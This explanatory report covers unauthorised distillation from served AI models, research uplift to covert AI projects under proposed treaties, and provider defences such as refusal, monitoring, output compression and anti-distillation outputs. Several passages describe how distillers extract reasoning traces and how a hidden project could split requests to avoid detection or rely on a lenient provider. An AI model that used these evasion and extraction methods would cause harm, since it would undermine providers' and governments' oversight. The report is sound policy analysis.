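# Keeping publicly served AI models from helping with illegal AI research or training rival models

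## What can an outsider take from an AI model that anyone can query?

Most of today's strongest AI systems are large language models, programs that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A developer trains such a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next token well. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can download and run the resulting open-weight model. Others keep the weights on their own computers and sell access through an app or an application programming interface (API, a channel through which one program sends requests to another), as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do with their leading models. A model that outsiders use this way is a *served model*, and the company that runs it and controls access is the *provider*.

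In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said that the file containing a leading model's weights is probably several terabytes. A thief who copied it, she said, would have the model's abilities without needing the expert team, the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into developing them. Toner heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and is a former OpenAI board member.

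An ordinary customer of a served model gets its answers but has no access to that file. The answers are still useful to people whom the provider may not want to help, including researchers doing kinds of AI research that several proposals would ban and companies that want to train a rival model.

### What a request and a response contain

A request is mostly text. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a reference page for programmers, it can also include images and files, and the customer can attach tools for the model to use, such as web search or the customer's own code. The request also includes settings, such as a cap on the length of the output. The response usually contains a message with either an answer or a refusal. It may also contain calls to the tools, and it includes a count of the tokens that the provider will bill.

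Current models generate a good deal of text before the answer. They restate the problem, try an approach, check it and sometimes drop it for another. This text is the *reasoning trace*, often called the chain of thought. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, it can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. OpenAI charges customers for all of these tokens but shows them only a summary, on request.

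Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for the company's Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The response contains the answer and a summary of the reasoning (use Euclid's algorithm, do three divisions, get 21), which a separate model writes. On Anthropic's newer models, the summary is empty unless the customer asks for it, and no setting returns the original reasoning trace. The response also includes an encrypted copy of the full trace, which the customer cannot read but sends back with the next request so that the model can continue from it. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, in which each reasoning step has an encrypted signature and, optionally, a summary.

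An outsider who queries one of these models gets finished answers, perhaps a summary of how the model reached them, and a sealed package. The answers alone are enough for many purposes, including training another model.

### How distillation works

*Distillation* is training one model, the *student*, on the outputs of another, the *teacher*. When the teacher is a served model, the work goes roughly like this:

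1. The student's developer collects prompts that exercise the ability it wants: programming tasks, say, or mathematics problems, or customer complaints that need a reply.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and records the answers, along with whatever the provider shows of the reasoning.
3. It filters the results. Refusals and broken answers go, and so do wrong ones where the developer has a way to check, for instance by running the code.
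4. It trains the student on the pairs that remain, so that the student becomes more likely to answer such prompts as the teacher did.

The filtering can include quality checks that look for signs of a provider's countermeasures in the collected answers, according to a joint US advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

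Querying a model yields a dataset. Toner describes distillation today as largely a way to make synthetic training data, and she stresses that it is one part of a longer training process and cannot copy a model wholesale. The student model's developer still needs a model to start from, chips to train it on and people who know how to train it.

The word covers three rather different techniques, and they differ in what the student's developer must get from the teacher.

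**Training on the teacher's probabilities.** This is the original method, which Google researchers developed for image and speech recognition. A model of that kind computes a score $z_i$ for each possible answer $i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose three candidate answers score 6, 3 and 1. At $T=1$ their probabilities are about 95%, 5% and 0.6%, which tells a student little beyond which answer won. At $T=3$ they are about 64%, 24% and 12%, and now the student also gets a clear signal about which wrong answer came close. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained the student to match these softened probabilities. Where they also had the correct answers, they did better by minimising a weighted average of two errors, one measured against the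 teacher's probabilities and one against the correct answer. (They multiplied the first by $T^2$, because raising the temperature shrinks its effect on training by about that factor.)

A language model produces such a set of probabilities over its whole vocabulary at every token. These probabilities contain far more information than the one token that ends up in the text, but customers mostly cannot see them. OpenAI's interface has an optional field for the logarithms of token probabilities, but reasoning models do not support it, according to an error message quoted in a user's post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers the use of Claude through software written for OpenAI's models, Anthropic ignores requests for the same field and always returns it empty.

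**Training on the teacher's text.** Here the student's developer needs only what any customer receives. Researchers call this black-box distillation, as opposed to the white-box kind, which needs the teacher's probabilities or internal workings. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, sets out the usual version. Given prompts $x_i$ and the teacher's recorded responses $y_i$, the developer adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to maximise

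$$\sum_i \log q_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $q_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the student would write exactly that response to that prompt. This is ordinary training on examples, and the examples happen to come from another model. If the developer has reasoning traces it can put them into $y_i$ as well, and the student then learns to write out the working along with the result. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) cites several recent projects that did this to improve a student's reasoning.

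**Using the teacher as a judge.** In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, its attempts are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A served model can do the scoring. The student's developer sends it an attempt and a list of criteria, and asks for a grade. Any customer can do this, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did it with Claude. The grade may be a single number, but it is useful for training even if the provider hides all of the model's reasoning.

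Some methods train the student on its own answers without needing the teacher's probabilities. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives feedback on those answers from the teacher's text. *SODA* describes another method, which trains a second model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's and rewards the student when its answers score well with that model.

An outside customer can train on a model's text and use the model as a judge, but mostly cannot train on its token probabilities. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, found no evidence that distillers had obtained token-level probabilities or full hidden reasoning from US providers. Anthropic says, however, that Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

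### When distillation is legitimate

Distillation is not disreputable in itself. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and Toner notes that academics routinely distil commercial models for research, which the industry largely accepts as long as they are not building a competitor. Even the three US agencies, in an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, call the technique legitimate and useful. AI companies also distil each other's models more than their terms of service would suggest. Sokhansanj cites Elon Musk's court testimony that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

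*Unauthorised distillation* is distillation from a served model against the provider's terms or access rules. The training method and each individual request may be identical to those used in permitted distillation, which is a large part of why providers find it hard to stop.

### Research uplift is a different problem

A served model can also help a rival, or a project that is breaking the law, without anyone training on its outputs. It can write training code, design experiments, or work out why a cluster of chips keeps failing. *Research uplift* is the extra speed or skill that a project gains in AI research by using a model this way. Uplift comes from acting on the model's answers, whereas distillation uses them as training data, for which it hardly matters whether they solved anyone's problem.

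Suppose an engineer's training run, spread over several hundred chips, stalls every night. She pastes the logs into a chat window, and the model traces the fault to one machine and writes a patch. Hiding the model's reasoning trace doesn't hinder her, because the patch works without it. A detector that looks for mass collection of answers is also unlikely to flag her, because she has sent only one conversation from one account.

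Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt that distillers used, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and give insights backed by complete and transparent reasoning. Many paying customers might write the same thing, but Anthropic saw variations of it tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. A model that refused all AI research, or couldn't do any, would still answer every one of them, because data analysis is not AI research.

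The two problems sometimes overlap. A developer that uses a served model to grade its student model's attempts delegates part of its research and collects training data in the same request. A company can also do both separately. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, the Chinese company MiniMax distilled Claude's reasoning and programming abilities to improve its M2 model, and also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for in-house software development. Blocking the distillation alone would not have ended the programming help.

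### Where a provider can step in

There are four main measures, and they act at different points between the request and the response.

In *capability restriction*, the provider removes the risk before any request arrives by serving a model that lacks the ability in question. In *robust refusal*, the model or a filter around it declines to help, and keeps declining if the user tries to get around the refusal. In *passive monitoring*, the provider checks traffic records across many requests and accounts for signs of large-scale training work or output collection, without changing the answers. In *output compression*, the provider gives the user a shorter or less informative version of the model's text, such as a summary of the reasoning.

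At that same last point, a provider can alter the text instead of shortening it, producing *anti-distillation output* that still serves a reader but trains a student model badly. The NSA, CISA and FBI similarly recommend subtly changing the responses that suspected distillers receive.

Providers already combine these measures. Anthropic uses output compression, supplying only a summary of the reasoning, and several of its newer models may refuse requests meant to draw the reasoning out in the answer, which makes the summary harder to get around. OpenAI discards encrypted reasoning if a customer switches to a different model family or moves the reasoning to another organisation, and describes this as a safeguard against distillation.

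Providers can also use monitoring to decide who gets which model. The advisory recommends moving suspected distillers to a less capable model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). If the suspicions are right, legitimate customers keep the stronger model. But Toner expects many of the possible defences to flag legitimate activity as well, and a customer moved by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why. The risk to legitimate customers therefore depends largely on the detector's *false-positive rate*, the share of legitimate users or requests that it wrongly flags.

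## When would AI research be illegal, and what would a hidden project gain from public models?

No country appears to forbid research into making AI more capable. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI and places obligations on companies that sell it, but it exempts research and development done before a product reaches the market. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, but not organisations that only develop the technology. California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not prohibit experiments on the grounds that they might produce a stronger model.

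American officials have gone further against distillation. According to LawAI, a legal think tank, in April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum warning of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities, and a House committee advanced a bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Both concern the copying of American models, so neither would affect a Chinese company that improved its models through its own research.

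So far, therefore, AI research would be illegal only under proposed rules. Two of these proposals are detailed enough to show what a provider might have to prevent.

### Plan A: monitored data centres and slower algorithms

*AI 2040* (July 2026) is a year-by-year scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group recommends this scenario, which it calls Plan A. In it, the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly and so delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. The forecasters give something like this a 5–20% chance of happening, according to a summary of an interview by Rodriguez and Cox.

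In the deal's first step, as Alexander (2026) describes it in *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones through customer records, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text, though he isn't listed as an author. He says the monitoring equipment would take a year or two to get ready. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* already recommends some of the groundwork, namely building a fully verifiable data centre and having intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's cooperation.

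The scenario has two kinds of data centre. Research data centres allow training runs and experiments. Companies still own them, but American and Chinese devices monitor and log activity inside. Almost all of the code and results become public, but the models' weights stay inside. Inference data centres only run finished, approved models. Anyone can send requests to these models, and only their outputs leave the data centre.

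Within the research data centres, a limit on capabilities rises at the same rate for both countries, and regulators can ban particular techniques. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning as they work. American regulators fear it would undermine safety testing and help any covert project, and both countries ban it after a heated argument between their presidents.

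The authors want progress to come from more chips rather than better algorithms, because a covert project can't easily copy chips, while algorithmic ideas spread through the people who know them. Their very rough guess is that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under their preferred level of openness, and about 14% even if researchers were confined to secure sites. Their main remedy is to stop dangerous algorithms from being developed at all.

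According to RAND, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a project with 1/200 of the chips it needs would make up the shortage in about five years if it got all the new algorithms.

It is doubtful that governments could hold algorithms back this well. One critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, imagines an Indian company publishing a training method that makes models smarter, and an overstretched American regulator noticing only after everyone has copied it. He doubts that governing algorithms could slow progress by more than a factor of two, and would rather control chips, which are physical objects. A Plan A author has reportedly accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, because openness alone wouldn't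 remove the incentive to look for better algorithms.

### How many chips could a covert project hide?

AI computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, the same group's earlier scenario, defines these as AI-relevant computing power converted into units of Nvidia's H100 chip.

*Plan A* estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. In the comments on AI Futures Project's follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a reader quotes this estimate and gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A reply from the project's side says this figure is "before accounting for detection".

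The story itself uses a smaller number. According to one of its authors, the covert project in the relevant branch has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million. That is 0.25% of the total, well inside the estimated range. The figure isn't discounted for the chance of getting caught, because it describes a project that is still running. The same author thinks a project of this size would very likely be caught eventually.

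Smuggling on this scale has already happened. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China through 2025 in violation of American export controls, with a median estimate of 660,000. A covert project would have a harder job than these smugglers, who only had to get chips past export officials and faced no foreign inspectors in China, but 500,000 hidden chips is still plausible.

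In the scenario, about half of the 200 million go to AI research and development, so the legal projects have roughly 200 times as much computing power for research as the covert one. The authors think the deal can last because of this gap. According to Alexander, even a covert project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to build an AI that gave its owner a decisive advantage.

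### The MIRI draft: a cap on training and a list of restricted research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, wants to halt work toward artificial superintelligence. In November 2025, its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for a proposed coalition led by the United States and China.

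The draft bases its limits on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Countries would ban any run above $10^{24}$ operations, and any further training of an existing model above $10^{23}$. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ could go ahead under supervision. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at around $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, some twenty times the $10^{24}$ cap.

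Owners would have to register any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents and accept monitoring. A rough calculation shows why the line is so low. An H100 does about $10^{15}$ operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach the cap:

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 0.4 \times 10^{15}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds}$$

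A covert project with 500,000 would pass it in about an hour and a half.

The treaty would also forbid some research, including work on methods that make frontier models more capable or cheaper to train. It would also forbid work on methods that make the treaty harder to verify, such as training across many scattered machines or on consumer hardware. Asking a chatbot to help improve a training algorithm could be part of a crime, even if the person didn't own a large computing cluster.

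People could keep using existing models, so data centres would still run them on a large scale. The drafters say they are uncertain how hard it would be to monitor this use, called inference. Their uncertainty matters because answering a request for research help is also inference. An inspector could confirm that a data centre is not training any models without knowing whether one of its customers is using a model to design a banned experiment.

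### What a served model would lend to a covert project

A covert project is short of chips, and probably of people too, since it can't advertise for researchers or let them publish. A legally served model could ease both shortages by doing some of the researchers' work on someone else's permitted hardware.

Suppose the scenario's covert project splits its 500,000 H100-equivalents evenly between running copies of an AI that devises and codes experiments and running the experiments themselves. If it instead bought the use of public models running on another 500,000 H100-equivalents, and used all its own chips for experiments, it would double the compute for both. The purchase would use about 0.5% of the roughly 100 million H100-equivalents that the scenario leaves for everything other than AI research.

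According to the AI Futures Project's best guess, cutting research computing power tenfold makes an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own development) go six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the relationship holds for smaller changes, doubling the computing power would speed the project up by a factor of

$$6^{\log_{10} 2} \approx 1.7$$

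or between about 1.5 and 1.9 over the interval. A project that needed ten years would need about six.

That is an illustration, not a forecast. It may be too low, because the public model could be better than anything the covert project could build, and its advice would then be worth more than the chips it runs on. It may also be too high, because the project has to run its experiments on its own chips, and beyond some point it would have more ideas than it could test. One participant in the discussion of Plan A thinks that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If he is right, advice from a public model would help the project much less than extra chips would.

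Plan A says the AIs released to the public "should be bad at AI research", in a passage quoted by *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario. The AIs that do research run only inside the research data centres, next to the chips they control, under the strictest monitoring. Plan A depends on restricting the capabilities of public models more than most plans would. It publishes most new algorithms, so a covert project could read the ideas but would lack the labour to build on them. In the mid-2030s it also makes AIs at the level of top human experts available to the whole world, and an unrestricted public model could replace the project's missing scientists.

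Under the MIRI draft, public models would stay roughly as capable as they are today, which would limit how much they could help a hidden project. But a hidden project might matter more, because the legal projects would no longer be far ahead of it. One of Plan A's authors worries about a long halt in which a hidden project with 100,000 chips slowly makes its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient while diplomats are still arguing about how to restart. In his example, the project ends up a few years from fully automating AI research, and superintelligence would probably follow within a few years of that.

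### How much do today's models speed up AI research?

The AI companies' own figures suggest that models now do much of the engineering. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. OpenAI announced that month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

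METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures the length of tasks that a model fails half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. In May 2026 it put Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, compared with about one hour for a Claude model from early 2025. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and task length is not a measure of research speed.

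There is less independent evidence on whole research projects, and it is less favorable to AI agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

None of this measures how much models speed up research. A company whose model writes 80% of its code is not necessarily five times faster, because writing code may not have been what limited its speed. The evidence is more worrying for covert projects, though, because models are strongest at engineering and a covert project might have very few good engineers, while Anthropic has plenty. Models are still bad at judging which results to believe, so the project would need good scientists of its own for that.

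CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese developers are using distillation to secure lasting gains from American models just as AI-assisted research engineering nears the point where it could speed up AI development. MiniMax, one of the companies accused of distilling Claude, already claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. So a developer that has distilled a strong enough model may no longer need the original for research help.

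### Would a covert project send its work to a monitored provider?

A covert project that used public models under Plan A would be taking a considerable risk. Providers may run only comparatively weak models without keeping records, and the scenario caps such use worldwide at 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to *Is it Actually a Deal?*. A covert project that somehow obtained a tenth of that would add only 2% to its own 500,000 H100-equivalents. All other AI use is subject to partial or full record-keeping, and other governments have physical access to where it runs.

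The penalties would be severe too. Each side in the scenario can destroy the other's chips if the deal breaks down. The critic who would rather control chips thinks there is a more than 70% chance that, even without Plan A's monitoring, spies would uncover a covert project and someone would then bomb it. The companies that distilled Claude in 2026 sent Anthropic enormous amounts of traffic, but they mainly risked losing their accounts. A project that must stay secret to survive has much stronger reasons not to send details of its experiments to a foreign company's servers.

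The project wouldn't have to describe them, however. Much AI research work looks like ordinary software engineering, and a request to fix a slow data pipeline reveals little. The project could keep its most revealing questions for its own models and send the rest to public ones. A government might also pressure a provider in its own country to ignore such use, in which case the deal would depend on how well each country can check the other's providers.

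Monitoring of everyone's AI use may not survive in the form the scenario describes. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that in an economy run on AI, the records would let governments watch practically everything. One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work tolerably with much more unrecorded use and without its ban on advanced open-weight models. That may well be right about the deal as a whole, but both changes would help a covert project, so hindering one would depend more on the restriction on what public models can do.

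### Would a stolen or open-weight model serve it better?

Running its own model is clearly better for a hidden project's secrecy. A project that has the weights can ask the model anything without leaving records with a provider, and can retrain the model if it refuses. But the model has to run on the project's own scarce chips. In the example above, the project would go back to using half of them for thinking.

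A state with a covert project would probably try theft first. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China might want to steal weights, algorithms or the unwritten know-how of training. He also noted that withholding a model can be a reason to steal it. Anthropic had not released its Mythos model to the public when he testified, so China would have had to steal it to find out what it could do. Restricting a served model could also encourage theft if the full version stayed on the provider's computers and everyone knew it was better.

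Plan A therefore makes protection of the weights a condition of the deal. In the story, the two governments resume building larger models only in January 2030, once they are confident that nobody can steal the models' weights. If a covert project steals them anyway, restricting the public model achieves little, because the project has the model itself.

Nobody can recall open-weight models that have already been published, so a covert project could still use them. Under a halt like MIRI's, the best served models would not pull further ahead of these, so making served models refuse would deprive the project of fairly little. Under Plan A, served models keep improving for years after the last advanced open-weight release, so providers control access to help that open-weight models can't give.

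A covert project could also try to narrow that gap by distilling the public model into its own model, which it could then run where the provider couldn't monitor it. In its follow-up post, the AI Futures Project asks researchers for better ways to bound how much capability can be gained this way. This is the only question on its list that is directly about what outsiders can take from a served model.

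## How much does a developer gain by training on another model's outputs?

In published experiments, small models improve a great deal when trained on the reasoning traces of stronger ones. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) started with a version of Qwen2.5 that has about 7 billion weights. Qwen2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained it on 1.2 million examples, each pairing a question in mathematics, programming or science with a reasoning trace and answer from a larger model, QwQ-32B. The small model's average score on 12 tests rose from 24% to 55%. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, its score rose from 8% to 53%. Its score fell on only one test, the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. That score went from 12.7% to 10.2%.

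Guha and colleagues found that models learn more from training sets much larger than the roughly 1,000 carefully chosen examples that projects such as s1 and LIMO used in early 2025. Their own models, with 7 billion weights, scored 14% on the 2024 AIME with 17,000 examples, 29% with 114,000, 61% with about a million and 69% with 1.2 million, although better questions and a change of teacher explain part of the rise. The final set contains roughly 10 billion tokens, according to *Lecture 7* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook by Nathan Lambert. That is about a thousand times as much text as in Alpaca, a training set from 2023. A developer who wants gains like these has to collect a lot of text, which gives a provider more chances to notice.

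Distillation also works for agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer over many steps. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, a later Alibaba model, on 100,000 records of GLM-4.7 doing programming and command-line tasks. Both models are open-weight. Qwen3-32B's average score on seven tests rose from 22.8% to 44.8%. Its score on SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, rose from 29% to 54%.

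Neither group got its best results from the teacher with the highest test scores. Raoof and colleagues compared five teachers by training an 8-billion-weight student on 10,000 records from each. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model, scored highest on the tests but produced the weakest student, which averaged 12%, while GLM-4.7's student averaged 18%. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning, which may have made Codex a worse teacher. That can't be the whole explanation, because Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 scores higher and its reasoning is open. A provider that blocks access to its newest model may therefore set distillers back less than one would expect from the model's test scores.

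### Reasoning traces compared with final answers

*OpenThoughts* can't show how much of the gain came from the traces and how much from the answers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports results for three small student models, each trained once on full traces and once on final answers alone. The tests were GSM8K, which has school word problems, and MATH, which has harder competition problems.

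| Student | GSM8K, answers only | GSM8K, with traces | MATH, answers only | MATH, with traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.2% | 30.1% | 6.5% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.2% | 57.7% | 6.8% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.1% | 74.9% | 10.4% | 44.2% |

The final answers in these tests are numbers or short expressions, so the students in the answers-only columns learned to state a result without working it out. A served model's ordinary responses usually include some explanation, so a distiller who can't see the reasoning trace would still get more to train on than these students did.

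Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, ran a similar comparison with commercial teachers. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Its GSM8K score rose from 0.8% to between 52% and 55%, depending on the teacher, whereas training on questions and answers alone raised it only to 3.4%. The student probably learned less mathematics than these figures suggest. A model of this size that scores below 1% on school word problems has most likely failed to give its answers in the required form, and almost any set of tidy solutions would fix that.

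On MATH, the same student reached 12–16% with traces and 11% without them, a much smaller difference. The Llama students in the table also gained little on MATH, while the Qwen student scored four times as high with traces as without. A student seems to need some knowledge of a subject before a teacher's solutions help much, and the Qwen model probably had more mathematics in its earlier training.

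### Why long tasks are harder to copy

Training on a teacher model's text efficiently passes on habits, such as setting out a problem in steps, checking a result or calling a tool in the correct format. It also works well for standard solution methods, because each one appears in many examples in nearly the same form.

Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, used Gemini 3 Pro to teach a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to operate websites. They kept 2,322 successful runs for training, averaging seven steps each. On WebArena, a test that uses working copies of a forum, an online shop and other sites, the Qwen model's success rate rose from 31.0% to 41.5%. Part of that gain came from the reasoning traces in the training data. In one shop task, the original model spent ten steps on filters and returned the wrong order, while the trained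 model found the right order in two steps.

On WebArena, the student closed about half of the gap between itself and its teacher. On WorkArena, which uses business software that was not in the training data, it closed about two fifths. On a version of WorkArena with longer tasks, it closed about a fifth. Its score there rose from 2.2% to 9.7%, while the teacher scored 41.6%. Lù and Reddy attribute the remaining gap on the longer tasks to the student's small size.

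Another likely reason is that mistakes add up over long tasks. Suppose a student gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It finishes a 10-step task about 90% of the time ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$), but a 100-step task only about 37% ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). A good teacher makes few mistakes, so records of its successes contain few examples of recovering from one. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a paper on how investors judged two Chinese models, says a student can come close to its teacher's benchmark scores without learning to recover from mistakes the way its teacher does.

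A student model has to make its own mistakes in an environment that responds to them if it is to learn to recover from errors. *Orchard* (2026) describes a common method for training agents. The developers first train the student on a teacher's transcripts, then use reinforcement learning in up to 64 sandboxes at once, where the student learns to fix errors and try other approaches. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which an agent can act without affecting anything outside. Even with a teacher's transcripts, developers still have to build these environments and find reliable ways to score what happens in them.

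### How a student improves without its teacher

Reinforcement learning depends on the student succeeding at least occasionally. In *Orchard*'s method, the student attempts each task eight times, and training reinforces the attempts that did better than the group's average. If all eight fail, there is nothing to reinforce. A student that succeeds in 0.1% of attempts will have at least one success in a group of eight only about 0.8% of the time. If distillation raises its success rate to 5%, the figure becomes

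$$1-(1-0.05)^8 \approx 34\%$$

and the student gets something to learn from in about a third of its groups.

Raoof and colleagues measured the effect of distillation (training on another model's outputs) on an 8-billion-weight model that averaged 2.7% on three agent tests. Reinforcement learning alone raised its score only to 3.6%, while distillation alone raised it to 15.1% and distillation followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 21.7%. On a wider set of seven tests, reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks made up for having a tenth of the teacher data. A student trained this way after distillation on 10,000 teacher records scored 27.9%, about the same as the 27.4% of a student with 100,000 records and no reinforcement learning.

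Once the student model is practising on its own, the teacher's ability no longer limits it, because its score depends on whether its program runs or its proof passes a checker. Losing access to the teacher at that point also sets the developer back less, so a provider that detects the distillation only after the first few thousand useful examples may be too late to prevent much of the gain.

A developer can also start without another model's outputs. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, points out that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone. The method was less efficient and the result rather erratic, but it worked. The post also says that American companies pay human experts to write out their reasoning, and that Chinese companies could do the same. The author thinks they use other models mainly because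 that is far cheaper.

The R1 example may overstate what a developer can achieve without distillation. DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, and US agencies say DeepSeek also used American models to help train V3. If so, the version of R1 that had no distilled reasoning examples may still have benefited from that earlier distillation. Raoof and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone barely worked, but they used a much smaller model on unfamiliar agent tasks, and a stronger model might have succeeded.

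### How much did leading Chinese models gain?

The NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the accused companies' AI strategy, and that it significantly shortens their development times and lowers their costs. According to Help Net Security, the agencies claim that Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models, had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to improve its models' reasoning. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because, they say, it leaves out the true cost of data that the company got by distillation.

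Lambert reached a more modest estimate in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, which he wrote when Anthropic disclosed the first three distillation campaigns against Claude. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have a negligible effect at most on its next model. But Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, if each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000. That much data could meaningfully improve a model, since the comparable training set for Ai2's Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens. Even so, he didn't consider distillation a crucial factor in these companies' results.

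His token estimate depends on a guess about the length of an exchange, and the quantity of data is a poor guide to its value. As he notes, researchers have often found that adding a particular teacher model's outputs makes the student model worse. On the other hand, Anthropic could count only the use of its own models that it had detected, and DeepSeek might have taken much more from other companies' models.

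Lambert later argued in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation is becoming less important. Developers mainly use it to give a model its first examples of reasoning, and then they have to generate and filter more data and run a great deal of reinforcement learning. As that later training grows, the first examples account for a smaller share of the final performance. He thinks distillation is still very useful when a developer moves into a new field, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead.

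Lambert and the agencies disagree about Kimi K3. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, the agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable to train the model. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late for training on its outputs to have had any effect on Kimi K3. He is reasoning from release dates, while the agencies may have information from providers or intelligence sources that he lacks. Moonshot could also have used the data in a late stage of training, in which case both claims would be partly right.

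Some companies probably depend on distillation more than others. Kevin Xu, who writes about Chinese technology, argues in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that losing access would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent companies most. Large technology companies have their own data, which Xiaomi gets from the use of its devices and ByteDance gets from video. By this account, ending distillation would slow an independent company like Moonshot more than ByteDance.

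Distillation may also save time and money more than it improves final quality. Lambert describes it as a shortcut to computing power, because a company short of chips can pay a provider to generate its training data. A developer might reach the same scores without distillation, but it would take longer and cost more. The agencies' claims about time and money could then be true even if Lambert is right about performance. "Core" is a stronger claim, and neither the amount of data taken nor the number of companies involved is enough to justify it.

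### What outsiders can and cannot tell

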